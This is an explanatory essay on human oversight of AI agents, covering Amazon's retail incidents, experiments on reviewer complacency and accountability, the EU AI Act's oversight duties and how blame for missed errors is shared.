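Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which followed these incidents, describes internal documents obtained by the Financial Times and CNBC. One document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. In another, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards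 for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

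It is therefore unclear whether the senior-approval rule ever existed. Treadwell's note supports the claim that Amazon planned more scrutiny for some changes, but that scrutiny could have taken many forms. The disputed rule is also separate from the peer review that Amazon has required for production access since the Kiro outage in its cloud business.

If Amazon's account of the wiki is right, approval of AI-written code wouldn't have prevented that incident, because a person acted on the bad advice. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to ask where the advice came from. Amazon concedes that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have, a problem that tighter limits address. Senior approval would also require a few experienced people to approve everybody's changes, and they might start doing so out of habit.

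In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed earlier research and interviewed civil servants who work with AI. They found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance departments and occasional approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision. An approval is of little use if somebody later gives the agent wider access.

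### Do people check more carefully when they are accountable?

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six online experiments with 1,370 people on AI complacency, its term for intentionally neglecting to check an AI's output. None involved software agents. In the first experiment, participants played marketing employees who checked four AI-written posts against a clothing shop's details. Two posts contained errors. One listed the shop as open around the clock, and the other advertised free shipping on all orders, although the offer began at $50.

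The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and no manager would look. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency had no clear link with accepting the two correct ones.

A second experiment found the same pattern among 160 retail workers, who were given an AI summary that invented customer praise for a range of colours. Complacency was not clearly linked to how long they had worked in retail.

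These results are weaker evidence for accountability than they appear. In the three experiments that tested acceptance, feeling accountable had no clear link with accepting false output apart from its link with complacency. The analyses also relied on people's ratings of how accountable they felt, and a conscientious person may both feel accountable and check carefully. The two groups also received different instructions about how thoroughly to check, and those instructions could have affected them even without a manager.

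The later experiments suggest when accountability matters most. In one, participants handled a refund request in which the AI's report left out a missing charger. Low accountability went with complacency most clearly when the procedure was complicated and participants also had other urgent work. In another, about clinic scheduling, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output if they shared the work with a team, but not if they worked alone. This is a reason to name one reviewer, even when several people use the agent.

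In the last experiment, participants reviewed an AI-written decision on a warranty claim. The researchers told some that their employer would judge them on following the procedure, and others that it would judge them on the result. Complacent people were more inclined to accept errors when the procedure counted, but not clearly so when the result counted. A manager who only counts ticks on a checklist may therefore encourage careless ticking, and would do better to ask what each test showed. Judging people only on results would be unfair, because a careful reviewer can still miss a defect that no reasonable test would have revealed.

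### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that adds a refund button to a shop doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories, but software that an agent builds, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, might.

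The article's duties fall mainly on the company that provides the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must make it possible for overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
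- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

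None of this applies yet. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The stand-alone date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

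### Can the reviewer act, and who is to blame for a missed error?

Giving somebody the job of reviewer doesn't ensure that they can do it. In mid-2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out what effective oversight requires. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the resulting report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four conditions: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control and suitable intentions. It also stresses time and resources. The first two conditions overlap with Passi and Singh's four components of oversight, but the last two concern the reviewer's state and motives.

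The shop owner meets these conditions only in part. The owner can check the amount of a trial refund but can't tell whether the code exposes a password. The owner has the power to stop a release, though an employee in the same position might need a manager's permission. Whether there is time to step in depends on the system. Nobody can stop a deletion that takes seconds, but a delay before it becomes final gives even a part-time reviewer a chance. Self-control is harder to maintain when approval prompts arrive all day, and the owner's intentions are mixed because they also want the button finished.

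These gaps affect how much blame a reviewer deserves. At the seminar, Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they are morally responsible and have suitable intentions. On this view, a reviewer isn't morally responsible for an error if the company denied them the knowledge or power to prevent it.

There is still a good case for holding reviewers responsible. The shop owner chose to use an agent and release its work, and benefits from the result. Customers need someone to answer for a wrong refund. If approving an agent's work had no consequences, people would have less reason to check it, and Le and Kunz's experiments give this some support.

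The case against holding the reviewer responsible is that the reviewer may simply be the easiest person to blame. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They point out that OpenAI presented its agent's users as responsible by telling them "you're always in control". Blaming the reviewer also takes pressure off the companies that could narrow credentials or slow deletions.

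A fair division of responsibility would hold reviewers responsible for what they could have known and changed. An owner who releases unreviewed payment code is responsible for that decision even if they couldn't see the flaw, because they knew they couldn't judge the code. If the hosting company had wrongly assured the owner that a credential couldn't delete live data, the company would deserve most of the blame for a deletion. An employer who expects one person to approve 60 changes an hour is responsible for much of what that person misses. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They also recommend that organisations obtain the right to see incident records and have them independently reviewed.
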